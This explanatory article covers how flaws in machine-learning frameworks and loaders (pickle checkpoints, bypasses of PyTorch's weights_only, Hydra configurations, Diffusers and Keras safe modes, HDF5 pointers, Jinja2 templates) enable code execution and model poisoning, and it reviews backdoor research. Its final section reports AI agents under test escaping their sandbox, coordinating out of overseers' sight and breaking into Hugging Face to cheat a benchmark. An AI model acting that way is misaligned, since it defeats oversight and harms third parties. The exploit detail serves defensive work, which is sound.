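# How flaws in machine-learning frameworks let attackers poison models, and the case for patching training software

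## What is training software, and how can a flaw in it poison a model?

Training software is all the code that a machine-learning model depends on while it learns from data. The main component is a framework, the library that engineers use to define and train a model. The best-known frameworks are PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Training software also includes libraries that read images and text, drivers for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, containers that bundle the software for a given machine, schedulers that start jobs and trackers that record them. Much of this code is open source, and many organisations use it. Like all large programs, it contains flaws, some of which let an outsider interfere with training. A patch is a change that removes a flaw, usually released as a new version of the software.

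Engineers who use these tools write very little of the code they run. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) recounts that when Google moved its translation product to neural networks, the product's own code shrank from 500,000 lines to 500. Those 500 lines depend on TensorFlow, which had about 2.5 million lines. Frameworks in turn depend on other people's packages. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that TensorFlow depended on 97 Python modules, and Caffe, an older framework for images, on 137 libraries.

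### A training run, step by step

Suppose a team wants to train a model to recognise road signs in photographs. An engineer first types one command, and an installer such as pip downloads the framework from a public registry, along with its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. The engineer trusts that the registry holds what the maintainers published, and that none of those maintainers, most of them strangers, has made a serious mistake. Once installed, a package normally runs with the same permissions as the engineer's own script.

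Next the script loads a starting checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training from scratch is expensive, so the team downloads a general image model from a hub such as Hugging Face and trains it further on road signs. The team trusts that the file holds only weights, although some formats can also carry code that runs when the file opens. It also trusts that the file is the one the publisher uploaded. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can confirm that the file is the same. But Lohn found in 2021 that machine-learning libraries generally skipped this check or relied on MD5, a method so weak that an attacker can build a harmless file and a malicious one with the same fingerprint.

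Next, a data loader picks photographs from storage, an image library such as OpenCV decodes them, and other code shrinks each one to the fixed size the model takes, for instance 224 by 224 pixels. Contrary to what the team assumes, a malformed file can do worse than cause an error message, and the shrunken picture can show something different from the one on disk.

The framework now passes a batch of pictures through the model and computes the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the correct labels. The pictures are stored as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a description of their shape, their number type and the device that holds them. Python code prepares the description, C++ code picks the right routine, and code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, does the arithmetic. Yang, Lin and colleagues explain in *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) that the lower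 layers of this code may rely on the upper ones to check the description. In one PyTorch operation, EmbeddingBag, the offsets had to be a one-dimensional list in certain cases, but the C++ code did not enforce this. A mismatched tensor could therefore reach code that worked correctly only for valid ones.

The framework uses the loss to calculate how each weight should change, and an optimiser applies the change. The cycle of reading, computing and updating repeats many thousands of times. The script periodically saves a checkpoint, often to storage that other jobs can reach, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. It also sends the loss and other measurements to an experiment tracker such as MLflow. The team trusts that no outsider can write to the checkpoint folder, and that the scheduler and tracker accept commands only from people with permission.

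### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data, code or settings so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Some authors use the word only for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, which its owner is likely to notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because it affects the model's behaviour only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger.

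*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that reads any stop sign with a post-it note on it as an 80 km/h limit. An attacker could teach the road-sign model this by adding pictures of stop signs with notes on them, labelled "80 km/h", to the training data. The model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly. Teams usually test a model's accuracy on pictures they held back from training, but this test misses the attack because none of those pictures shows a stop sign with a note.

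Researchers used to measure the tampering needed for a backdoor as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer, since even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a great deal of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the amount needed does grow with the dataset. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

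A hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

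Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the study did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Still, the attack needed few documents, and Anthropic argued in its own account of the study that attackers are limited more by whether they can get material into the training set than by the exact number of examples. A flaw in training software can remove that limit. Someone who can write to the folder that a training job reads can add 250 documents, a few megabytes of text, in seconds.

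### Three routes from a flaw to a poisoned model

An attacker has the most power when they can run their own commands inside the training job. A flaw that allows this is called a code execution flaw, and it can be an ordinary programming mistake. OpenCV's reader for BMP pictures copied a colour table into a fixed space in memory without checking the file's declared size for the table. Xiao and colleagues used a crafted picture to overrun that space and obtain a remote command line on a machine running a sample image classifier. This was a laboratory demonstration, and the program was classifying pictures, not training on them, but a training job that decoded strangers' pictures with the same reader would have had the same exposure.

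Such an attacker needs only to know which vulnerable version the victim runs and to have some way of getting a file or a request to it. Once in, the attacker can read the training script, the labels and the model's design, and could, for instance, alter the loss while the model trains. Gao and colleagues use the term code poisoning for attacks that work through the code and leave the stored dataset alone. They judge that this kind of attack requires the least from an attacker, who needs no access to the data or the model's design, and could reach the most victims. It can reach so many because code is shared, and *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) makes a similar point about insecure libraries. That paper cites a code-injection flaw in Keras, a popular interface to TensorFlow, whose CVE number (the public identifier of a known flaw) is CVE-2024-3660.

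Other flaws let an attacker change files or records but not run commands. A storage service might accept uploads without a password, or a tracker might let an attacker write outside its folder by using a crafted file name. The attacker can then add documents, swap a checkpoint or edit a setting such as the location of the dataset. To do this, the attacker needs network access to the service or an account on it, and must learn more about the training job than someone who can run commands, including where it keeps its files, what format it expects and when it reads them. A document added after the loader has finished with that part of the data has no effect, and a badly formed checkpoint stops the run.

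A flaw can also alter data on its way to the model with no foreign code running anywhere. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, did this with the step that shrinks pictures. Bilinear scaling, TensorFlow's default, computes each pixel of the small picture from at most four pixels of the large one. Going from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32 therefore ignores at least fifteen pixels in every sixteen. An attacker who knows which pixels count can change mainly those, so that the large picture looks innocent and the small one shows something else. Formally, the attacker takes an innocent picture S and a target T and looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

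|scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel,

where ε is a small tolerance. Quiring and Rieck trained small networks on a standard set of tiny images, which they had first enlarged, with a black square in one corner as the trigger. Once they had altered 5% of the training pictures the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the square by way of scaling did not lower the success rate. The attacker has to get pictures into the dataset and must know the scaling method and the model's input size. An insider would know both, and an outsider could often guess them from a framework's defaults.

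Lohn calls such attacks easy to detect and thwart once defenders look for them. That seems too hopeful about detection, since the two published detectors Quiring and Rieck tried missed the hidden squares. Prevention is easier, because a scaling method that averages every pixel makes it much harder for an attacker to hide anything.

Scaling is the best-demonstrated case, but there are others. Xiao and colleagues noticed similar mismatches in how frameworks and ordinary image viewers parse a picture. *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017) points out that a memory error could let one malicious input corrupt the entire table of training examples, including those that honest people supplied.

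A careful team inspects its dataset by looking at samples, filtering out suspicious items and recording a hash of the approved version. These checks cover only the stored files at the time of inspection. Code inside the training job can change a batch in memory after the loader has read the approved file, and the file's hash stays the same. An attacker with write access can also change the files after the inspection, which works unless the job checks the hash again as it reads them. Dataset checks also don't cover checkpoints or settings. Even a second hash check doesn't stop the scaling attack, because the poison was already in the approved file, where a reviewer looking at the full-size picture would be unlikely to see it.

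Attackers have reasons to break into training machines other than poisoning models. A training job runs unattended for days, so it usually holds the passwords and access keys for the data store and the tracker. It often connects to storage shared by a whole department, so an attacker who compromises one job may be able to reach others. GPUs are also expensive, which makes time on them worth stealing. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how attackers compromised Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and used it to install cryptocurrency miners. An intruder who only wants the hardware can end up with much the same access as one who targets the model.

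### What kinds of flaws researchers have found

In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues searched the change logs of seven libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and NumPy, up to September 2021 and identified 683 vulnerabilities. Errors in managing memory made up 33%, numeric errors such as integer overflow 28.9%, and buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes past the space set aside for it, 14%. Most of the flaws had obvious effects. About 30% used up memory or some other resource, 26% caused a segmentation fault (the operating system halts a program that touches memory it may not use) and 20% caused some other crash. About 22% made the library produce unexpected results.

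In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted 3,049 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe. Their data ran to January 2023 and included 443 official CVEs. Poor control of resources such as memory and tensors was the largest group, with 950 cases, and faulty calculation accounted for 418.

These totals are a poor measure of danger. Lai and colleagues found most of their cases by searching developers' notes for terms such as "crash", "overflow" and "memory leak" and reviewing the hits by hand, so the count includes many bugs that nobody has shown to be exploitable. TensorFlow accounted for 2,154 of the 3,049 vulnerabilities and 407 of the 443 CVEs, while PyTorch accounted for 217 vulnerabilities and one CVE. But TensorFlow was also the only one of the five projects that published official security advisories,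 which name a flaw, the affected versions and the fix, so the gap probably reflects differences in record-keeping more than differences in safety.

Most of these flaws are nearly useless for poisoning. If a crash stops the run, the team notices and restarts from the last checkpoint with the weights unchanged. An attacker planting a backdoor needs a change that goes unnoticed and teaches the model a specific behavior. A numeric error that turns the loss into infinity or "not a number" does neither, because learning visibly stalls. Many framework flaws also depend on unusual function arguments. For example, one TensorFlow operation accepted an invalid axis number and then accessed memory outside its bounds. The team's own training script normally sets those arguments, and anyone who can edit that script can poison the model without the flaw.

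There are exceptions. Of the 15 CVEs that Xiao and colleagues listed, 12 threatened only a crash or a hang, but the same research produced the BMP picture that opened a command line. Stevens and colleagues add that an attacker may prefer a weaker flaw that silently skews results, because it is less likely to trigger a defence than a full break-in. If there are many such flaws, they should be among the 22% with unexpected results. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues sorted those by cause and symptom, so their study doesn't show how many an attacker could control.

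Researchers are still finding new bugs in frameworks. In 2026 Yang and colleagues used language models to read PyTorch's source code and found 31 new bugs, 26 of which maintainers confirmed. Denial of service also remains common. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the packages behind 52 open-source language models and found that denial of service made up 32.5% of the vulnerabilities.

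Published advisories show a more worrying mix of flaws. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model components. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. Many of the affected packages serve chatbots and agents and have no part in training, so the figures do not apply directly to training software. But all three weaknesses can let an attacker run code. Training scripts also use deserialization, which means rebuilding objects in memory from a saved file, whenever they load a checkpoint in a format that stores objects.

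## How can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

The risk in loading a checkpoint comes from what the training script saves with the weights, which are themselves only numbers and fairly safe to read. To resume an interrupted run, the script also needs the optimiser's state, the step it had reached and sometimes the model's whole design. These are Python objects of many types, and by default PyTorch saves them with pickle, Python's built-in format for objects. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a pickle file as a simple program for reconstructing objects, which Python executes when it loads the file.

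PyTorch's manual page on saving and loading, *Serialization semantics*, describes a checkpoint as a ZIP archive. Each tensor's numbers are stored in a separate file, and a file called data.pkl holds the pickle instructions for rebuilding the objects.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

Python reads the instructions one by one and keeps unfinished objects on a pile called a stack. The simplest instructions put a number, a piece of text or an empty list on the stack. Others combine objects already there, for example by adding an item to a list.

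The dangerous instructions deal with functions and classes. GLOBAL imports a function or class, identified by its name and its module's name, and puts it on the pile. REDUCE calls a function from the pile, using arguments that earlier instructions put there, and leaves the result in their place. BUILD fills in an object's internal state. To rebuild a tensor, a pickle file needs a GLOBAL for PyTorch's tensor-rebuilding function, a few simple instructions that supply the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers, and a REDUCE to call the function.

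Pickle can rebuild new classes that programmers define because it doesn't limit what GLOBAL may import. An attacker can therefore write a file that imports a function from Python's standard library for running operating-system commands, and calls it with a command of their choice. The command runs during loading, before the training script receives anything to inspect, and with all the permissions of the training job. The remaining instructions can then build a working model, so the engineer may notice nothing.

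Pickle's ability to run code when a file is loaded is not a bug. *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024), an article by the software security company JFrog, argues that a library that runs code from a malicious pickle file needs no CVE because there is nothing to fix.

Downloaded models are the obvious danger, but a team's own checkpoints can also run an attacker's code. A job that restarts after a crash reloads its latest checkpoint. If it uses ordinary pickle to do this, an attacker with only write access to the checkpoint folder can run commands inside the job by replacing that file.

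### PyTorch's restricted reader

PyTorch's maintainers responded by adding an option to `torch.load`, the function that opens checkpoints. According to *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the option restricts loading to tensors, a few related PyTorch types and basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries.

With weights_only=True, PyTorch replaces Python's pickle reader with its own. In the source code for this reader, GLOBAL no longer imports anything. Instead, the reader looks the name up in a table of permitted types and about a dozen functions for rebuilding tensors, and stops with an error if the name is missing. REDUCE can call only what is in the table, and BUILD works only on tensors, model parameters and ordered dictionaries. Users can add their own classes to the table, but the reader always rejects anything from four modules that give access to the operating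 system or Python's internals.

The option was off by default until version 2.6, when the maintainers turned it on, which broke some existing code. In *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies*, the announcement on PyTorch's developer forum, mikaylagawarecki warned that files containing a whole saved model would no longer load, and that files with NumPy arrays would need extra permissions. According to the error message, loading will probably succeed with the option off, but users should turn it off only if they trust the source. An engineer with a deadline therefore has an easy way round the protection.

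### CVE-2025-32434: a path around the reader

PyTorch's documentation described weights_only=True as safe. Engineers who knew the dangers of pickle therefore relied on it, as noted in *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. They assumed that torch.load sent every file through the restricted reader.

Setting weights_only=True did not prevent this, because torch.load also opened TorchScript archives. TorchScript is a PyTorch format that stores a model's computation together with its weights, so that the model can run without Python. *Detect TorchScript archives in torch.load*, a PyTorch change older than the weights_only option, made the function look for a file called constants.pkl at the top level of the archive and, if it found one, pass the archive to TorchScript's own loader. Whoever made the file could therefore decide which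 loader would open it, whatever the user had set.

JFrog had come close to this in December 2024, when its researchers showed that a TorchScript model opened with weights_only=True could overwrite any file the victim could write to. The attack took effect when the victim ran the model on some input, and it could write only pickle files. But an attacker could use it to replace a pickle file that another program would later open without restrictions. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025) describes how Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song, security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, studied TorchScript's inner workings, found several flaws and were eventually able to run commands of their choice.

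OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected, with the fix in 2.6.0. The flaw was not in the restricted reader itself. Since 2.6.0, torch.load stops with an error if someone tries to open a TorchScript archive with weights_only=True.

### CVE-2026-24747: a hole in the reader

Nine months later, an advisory described a problem in the restricted reader and again credited Zhou. The reader let files create only harmless types of object, on the assumption that this made the files safe, but it did not check everything a file could do with those objects.

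In the older source code, the reader checked that the target was a list before adding an item to it. It made no equivalent check for SETITEM, the instruction that stores a value under a key in a dictionary. A file could therefore use SETITEM on something else, such as a tensor, and write to the memory that holds the tensor's numbers.

The other gap was that the reader did not check a tensor's stated size against its data. The pickle instructions state how many numbers the tensor's storage contains, while the numbers themselves are in a separate file in the archive. Inga Cherny of the network security company Cato Networks found the same kind of mismatch in December 2025. Cherny (2026) explains in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* that a file could declare a large tensor but supply only a few bytes. PyTorch would then set aside a small space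 in memory but produce a tensor that could read and write far beyond it.

An attacker who can write outside the allotted memory may be able to overwrite data that determines what the program does next. This is usually harder than getting a pickle file to call a function, because it depends on how memory is laid out on the victim's machine. OSV's advisory, *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), therefore describes memory corruption as a definite result and code execution as a possible one. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, uses similar wording and gives 2.10.0 as the first fixed version. The fix added validation of instructions and storage sizes.

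PyTorch's maintainers documented the mode's limits on 27 October 2025, three months before the advisory. The manual now warns that weights_only=True does not prevent denial of service and that memory corruption "might still be possible". It also warns that a file can load without errors and still produce an object that causes trouble later, such as a table of positions that point outside the tensor they belong to. Other guidance is less careful. Bandit, a popular tool that checks Python code for security mistakes, has a rule, *B614*, that lists weights_only=True as one of two "safe alternatives" to an unrestricted load.

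Libraries built on PyTorch have also had checkpoint flaws. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) described one that let a malicious checkpoint run code in a widely used collection of image models. Version 1.0.26 fixed it.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Bandit's other safe alternative is safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face. A safetensors file contains tensors and one block of descriptive text in JSON, a common format for structured data. It has no equivalent of GLOBAL or REDUCE, so a program that opens the file reads the description and copies the numbers, and never has to look up a function named in the file. PyTorch's *Security Policy* rates safetensors as the safest choice but also the most limited, since it cannot store arbitrary Python objects.

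JFrog advises people never to load untrusted models, even in the safetensors format. Its two examples of flaws in "safe" formats don't quite support this, because neither flaw was in safetensors. One was the TorchScript problem, and the other was in MLeap, a library that unpacked TensorFlow models without checking where the files would be written.

The better argument for JFrog's advice is that the weights are only one part of a published model. On Hugging Face, a language model is a folder that also contains a configuration file, which describes the model's design, and the files of its tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input. If the design is new, the folder may also include Python files. Safetensors protects none of these files. An attacker can tamper with a tokenizer without adding any code, since swapping the numbers of two words in its vocabulary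 changes the text that a model trains on. Safetensors also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when the publisher saved them.

### Configuration that runs as code

Unit 42 found three libraries in which the configuration was as dangerous as an unrestricted pickle file. They were NeMo, Nvidia's framework for building speech and language models; Uni2TS, a Salesforce library for forecasting; and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three used Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. A Hydra configuration can contain the name of a class and its settings, which a function called instantiate uses to create an object. The developers seem to have overlooked that instantiate also accepts the name of any function, including Python functions that run any text they receive as code. An attacker could run code just by naming one of those functions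 in the configuration and supplying the text.

NeMo packs a configuration file and a PyTorch checkpoint into one archive. It passed the configuration to Hydra without checking it, before building the model. Unit 42 believes it had done this since at least 2020. In January 2026, more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format.

Uni2TS and FlexTok stored their weights only in safetensors files, but this did not protect them. Uni2TS read its settings from a separate configuration file in the same folder. FlexTok could also read its settings from the metadata inside the safetensors file. It decoded the metadata with a Python function that cannot run code, but then passed the result to Hydra, which could. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used any of these flaws.

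All three projects now accept only names on a list of permitted ones. NeMo's fix, in version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304), is the most thorough of those that Unit 42 describes. NeMo first checks whether the name begins with that of a permitted library. But a permitted library may have imported a dangerous module, which an attacker can reach by a path that starts with the library's name, so NeMo also imports the object and checks what it is. FlexTok's developers updated their code in June 2025, and Salesforce fixed Uni2TS in July (CVE-2026-22584). Hydra's developers chose a weaker defence, a list of forbidden names, which an attacker can evade by using an indirect path to the same function. They acknowledge in their documentation that the list is incomplete. Unit 42 counted almost 50 libraries used by Hugging Face models that rely on Hydra in some way, but did not report how many are vulnerable.

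Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, runs Python files from a model's folder only if the user sets trust_remote_code=True. This setting is meant to keep strangers' code out, but a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, let attackers bypass it. An attacker could place a payload in a model's configuration file, and the ordinary command for loading the model would run it even with trust_remote_code=False, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on machines that also had kernels, an optional package that fetches ready-made GPU routines from Hugging Face. Version 5.3.0 fixed it.

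SC Media estimates that the vulnerable versions had 232 million downloads in the six months before the fix. The number of exposed machines must have been far smaller, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly and a download count for Transformers doesn't indicate whether kernels was also installed.

Software can also switch a safeguard off. Cherny found that NeMo set trust_remote_code to True in several of the routines that import models from Hugging Face (CVE-2025-33236). Anyone who used those routines ran whatever Python files came with the model, without agreeing to it or seeing a warning.

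### A check in one place and a load in another

The same setting failed for a different reason in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of Zafran Security found three flaws there, and The Hacker News reported that all three came from the gap between checking a model and loading it. Diffusers first requested the model's configuration from the hub and ran the trust check on it. A second request then fetched the rest of the folder, including any code. An attacker therefore needed to get code into the second download that the check had not seen in the first.

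One flaw (CVE-2026-44827) came from how the Diffusers library built file names. If the user did not ask for a custom pipeline (a script that controls how the model's parts work together), Diffusers turned None, Python's value for "nothing", into the file name None.py and looked for that file in the model's folder. The trust check worked out the name differently and did not flag the file, so an attacker who put code in None.py could run it on the machine of anyone who loaded the model.

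Another flaw (CVE-2026-45804) required the attacker to change the configuration between the first and second requests. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, and that the attack worked only the first time a machine downloaded the model. This would be a poor way to attack one particular company, but someone who controls a popular model could briefly publish a malicious configuration, then change it back, and attack whoever happened to be downloading the model at the time.

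The remaining identifier, CVE-2026-44513, covers several variants. In one, the check did not run if the user loaded the model from a local copy. Hugging Face fixed all three flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

### "Safe" modes and the people who use them

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub). Most offered partial protection or none. Hugging Face was the only hub with documented scanning of uploaded models, whereas PyTorch Hub downloads a code repository and runs its loading script.

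The team then searched for flaws in Keras's own format, with its safe_mode setting, and Skops, a format for scikit-learn models. The developers of both promised that a file could store a complete model and be loaded securely. Both formats describe the model in JSON, which cannot contain running code. But the description includes the names of Python classes and functions, and the loader fetches the actual classes and functions by name, much as GLOBAL does in pickle. The team found six flaws, each of which let a malicious file run code as it loaded.

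An attacker could write a Keras model file that listed a Python function for running system commands as a layer of the model (CVE-2025-1550). Version 3.9 limited imports to trusted modules, mostly parts of Keras. The researchers then built an attack entirely from functions inside Keras, one of which switched safe_mode off (CVE-2025-9906). They also found that Keras silently ignored safe_mode when opening files in its older HDF5 format, a flaw fixed in version 3.11.3 (CVE-2025-9905).

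Skops asked users to approve any unfamiliar type before loading. One attack presented a harmless type for approval, then used an ordinary object to reach Python's internals. In another, Skops checked a full name but used only the last part of it to choose which function to call. This resembles the mistake in Diffusers, where the code that passed the check also differed from the code that ran. In the third, a feature that writes model descriptions silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file was not a valid ZIP archive. Versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed these problems.

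Hugging Face's scanners did not make up for these weaknesses. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded their attack files several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It marked the first Keras attack "Unsafe", but it gave the same label to a model with a custom layer that did nothing. One scanner relied on the file's extension, so it reported that a malicious pickle file ending in .skops was "not a pickle".

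The researchers also surveyed people who load models, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 62 who answered, 53 had loaded or shared models, and these 53 rated how comfortable they would be running short scripts. For a Keras script, average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe_mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8, and half of those 8 were cybersecurity specialists. With PyTorch's weights_only, comfort rose less, from 5.9 to 7.0, and the number who worried fell from 28 to 13. Thirty-nine of the 53 also said that a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable.

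These settings block the simplest attacks, so it is reasonable to feel safer with them on, but not to stop worrying altogether, as nearly all the respondents outside cybersecurity did about Keras. The name of the setting may be part of the reason. With the protection off, both scripts could run arbitrary code, yet fewer people worried about weights_only=False than about safe_mode=False. The word "safe" seems to have made people warier when the setting was False and too trusting when it was True. The sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

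### Are untrusted models programs?

Framework maintainers' standard reply to reports like these is that models are code. PyTorch's security policy states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends running such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, and does not consider the dangers it lists to be vulnerabilities in PyTorch. Google's security team gave Digregorio and colleagues a similar answer in a private exchange about one of the Keras flaws, writing that a truly safe mode for Keras "isn't really possible" because "models are code".

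The evidence supports the maintainers on formats that can describe any Python object. Keras's developers blocked one way to run an attacker's code, and the researchers found another that used functions the fix had left available. Transformers, Diffusers and NeMo have to support new model designs, which often need new code.

But the claim is too broad for a file that holds only weights. Software can read an array of numbers without running a stranger's code, as safetensors shows. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, allows more than weights but limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations. This makes code execution unlikely but also makes the format much less useful for training. How far a model is a program therefore depends on the format and the software that loads it, and developers can choose both.

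The maintainers don't apply their own rule consistently either. PyTorch has published advisories for both failures of weights_only, which makes sense only if the mode is supposed to stop attacks. Yet on 29 January 2026, two days after the advisory about the same kind of mismatch, the PyTorch security team closed Cherny's December 2025 report of the size mismatch as out of scope. Google declined to fix the HDF5 problem, but Keras's own developers later fixed it. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers X-CLIP Checkpoint Conversion Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes a flaw in a Transformers tool for converting checkpoints, which a bug bounty programme also rejected as out of scope.

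The maintainers' position leaves users to decide whom to trust. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who could not upgrade asked how to fix CVE-2025-32434 in an old version. The reply was that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, and that they shouldn't do that anyway.

Many developers apparently make no such decision. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged, and found that public code on GitHub used 3,757 of them. In the recurring patterns of use, they found no step that verified where a model came from or cleaned it before loading. A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, since Protect AI's scanner was among those that flagged the harmless Keras layer.

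A careful developer can also trust the wrong file. Cherny describes how an attacker might imitate Meta's official account by registering "meta-1lama", with the digit 1 in place of an l, or might take over a trusted researcher's account. A matching hash would not reveal the takeover if the attacker published the hash along with the file.

A sandbox limits the damage to the rest of the network but offers less protection against poisoning. If a team loads an untrusted checkpoint in the sandbox where it trains, the attacker's code can reach the training script, the data and the new weights. The team would do better to open the file in a separate sandbox, save the weights as safetensors and move only those weights into the training sandbox, where it uses its own copy of the model's code.

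## How can a dataset exploit the software that reads it?

Whoever publishes a dataset chooses the files that other people's software will read. Plain text gives an attacker few opportunities, but training data comes in many other formats. The package page for Hugging Face's library for loading training data, *datasets 5.2.0* (2026), lists Parquet, HDF5, XML, PDF, 3D medical scans and several image and audio formats. Each format needs its own reader, often from another project, and any reader can contain a mistake like the one in OpenCV's code for BMP images.

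Some formats are also risky by design. HDF5, a format for large scientific arrays, lets a file point to numbers stored in a different file, which is convenient for a laboratory with terabytes of measurements. But it also lets a stranger who supplies an HDF5 file choose which other file the software opens on the reader's machine.

For years, a dataset in an unusual format could also come with a loading script, a Python program that Hugging Face's datasets library downloaded and ran on the user's machine. Hugging Face's own servers faced the same risk because they open public datasets to show visitors a preview. In a forum thread, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the company explained that it had disabled previews for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing them. The library's maintainers removed support for scripts in version 4.0.0, released in July 2025.

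Even a dataset without scripts can run code if the loader treats part of its configuration as a template, which is text with gaps for software to fill in. For example, a dataset split into a thousand numbered files can give one pattern for their names instead of listing them all. Jinja2, a popular template tool for Python, evaluates expressions in the gaps, so an attacker who writes the template may be able to run Python code. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode to prevent this, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* describes a way around it that the maintainers blocked in version 3.1.6.

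### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents used HDF5's pointers and a Jinja2 template to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the agents to test an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking real systems, to measure their full ability.

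According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in an isolated environment and could install software only through Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. From 8 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the attack that followed as an attempt to cheat. METR and Redwood Research, which sent three people to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour, found that the agents had coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board.

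On 11 July an agent published a dataset with an HDF5 file that pointed to files on Hugging Face's own server. When a worker (one of the machines that process datasets) opened the dataset to prepare a preview, it followed the pointer and returned those files' contents as if they were the first rows of data. The agents obtained the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained passwords and access tokens. Elastic, a security software company, notes that the agents had earlier tried to make the service fetch credentials from an internal web address. That failed because the service only contacted addresses on a permitted list, but the list did not stop it from reading local files.

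In this first step, the HDF5 file only disclosed the contents of other files, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, whose summary Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Gerd Heber, director of The HDF Group, which maintains the format, agrees in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (2026). Hugging Face's earlier *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the step sound worse by describing two ways of running code, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated this.

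Later on 11 July, an agent published a dataset whose metadata contained a Jinja2 template expression. The same loader evaluated the expression outside Jinja2's sandbox and ran the agent's command on the worker. An agent then used this method to install a small control script. The script fetched new commands from a Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset, so the agents never had to contact the workers directly.

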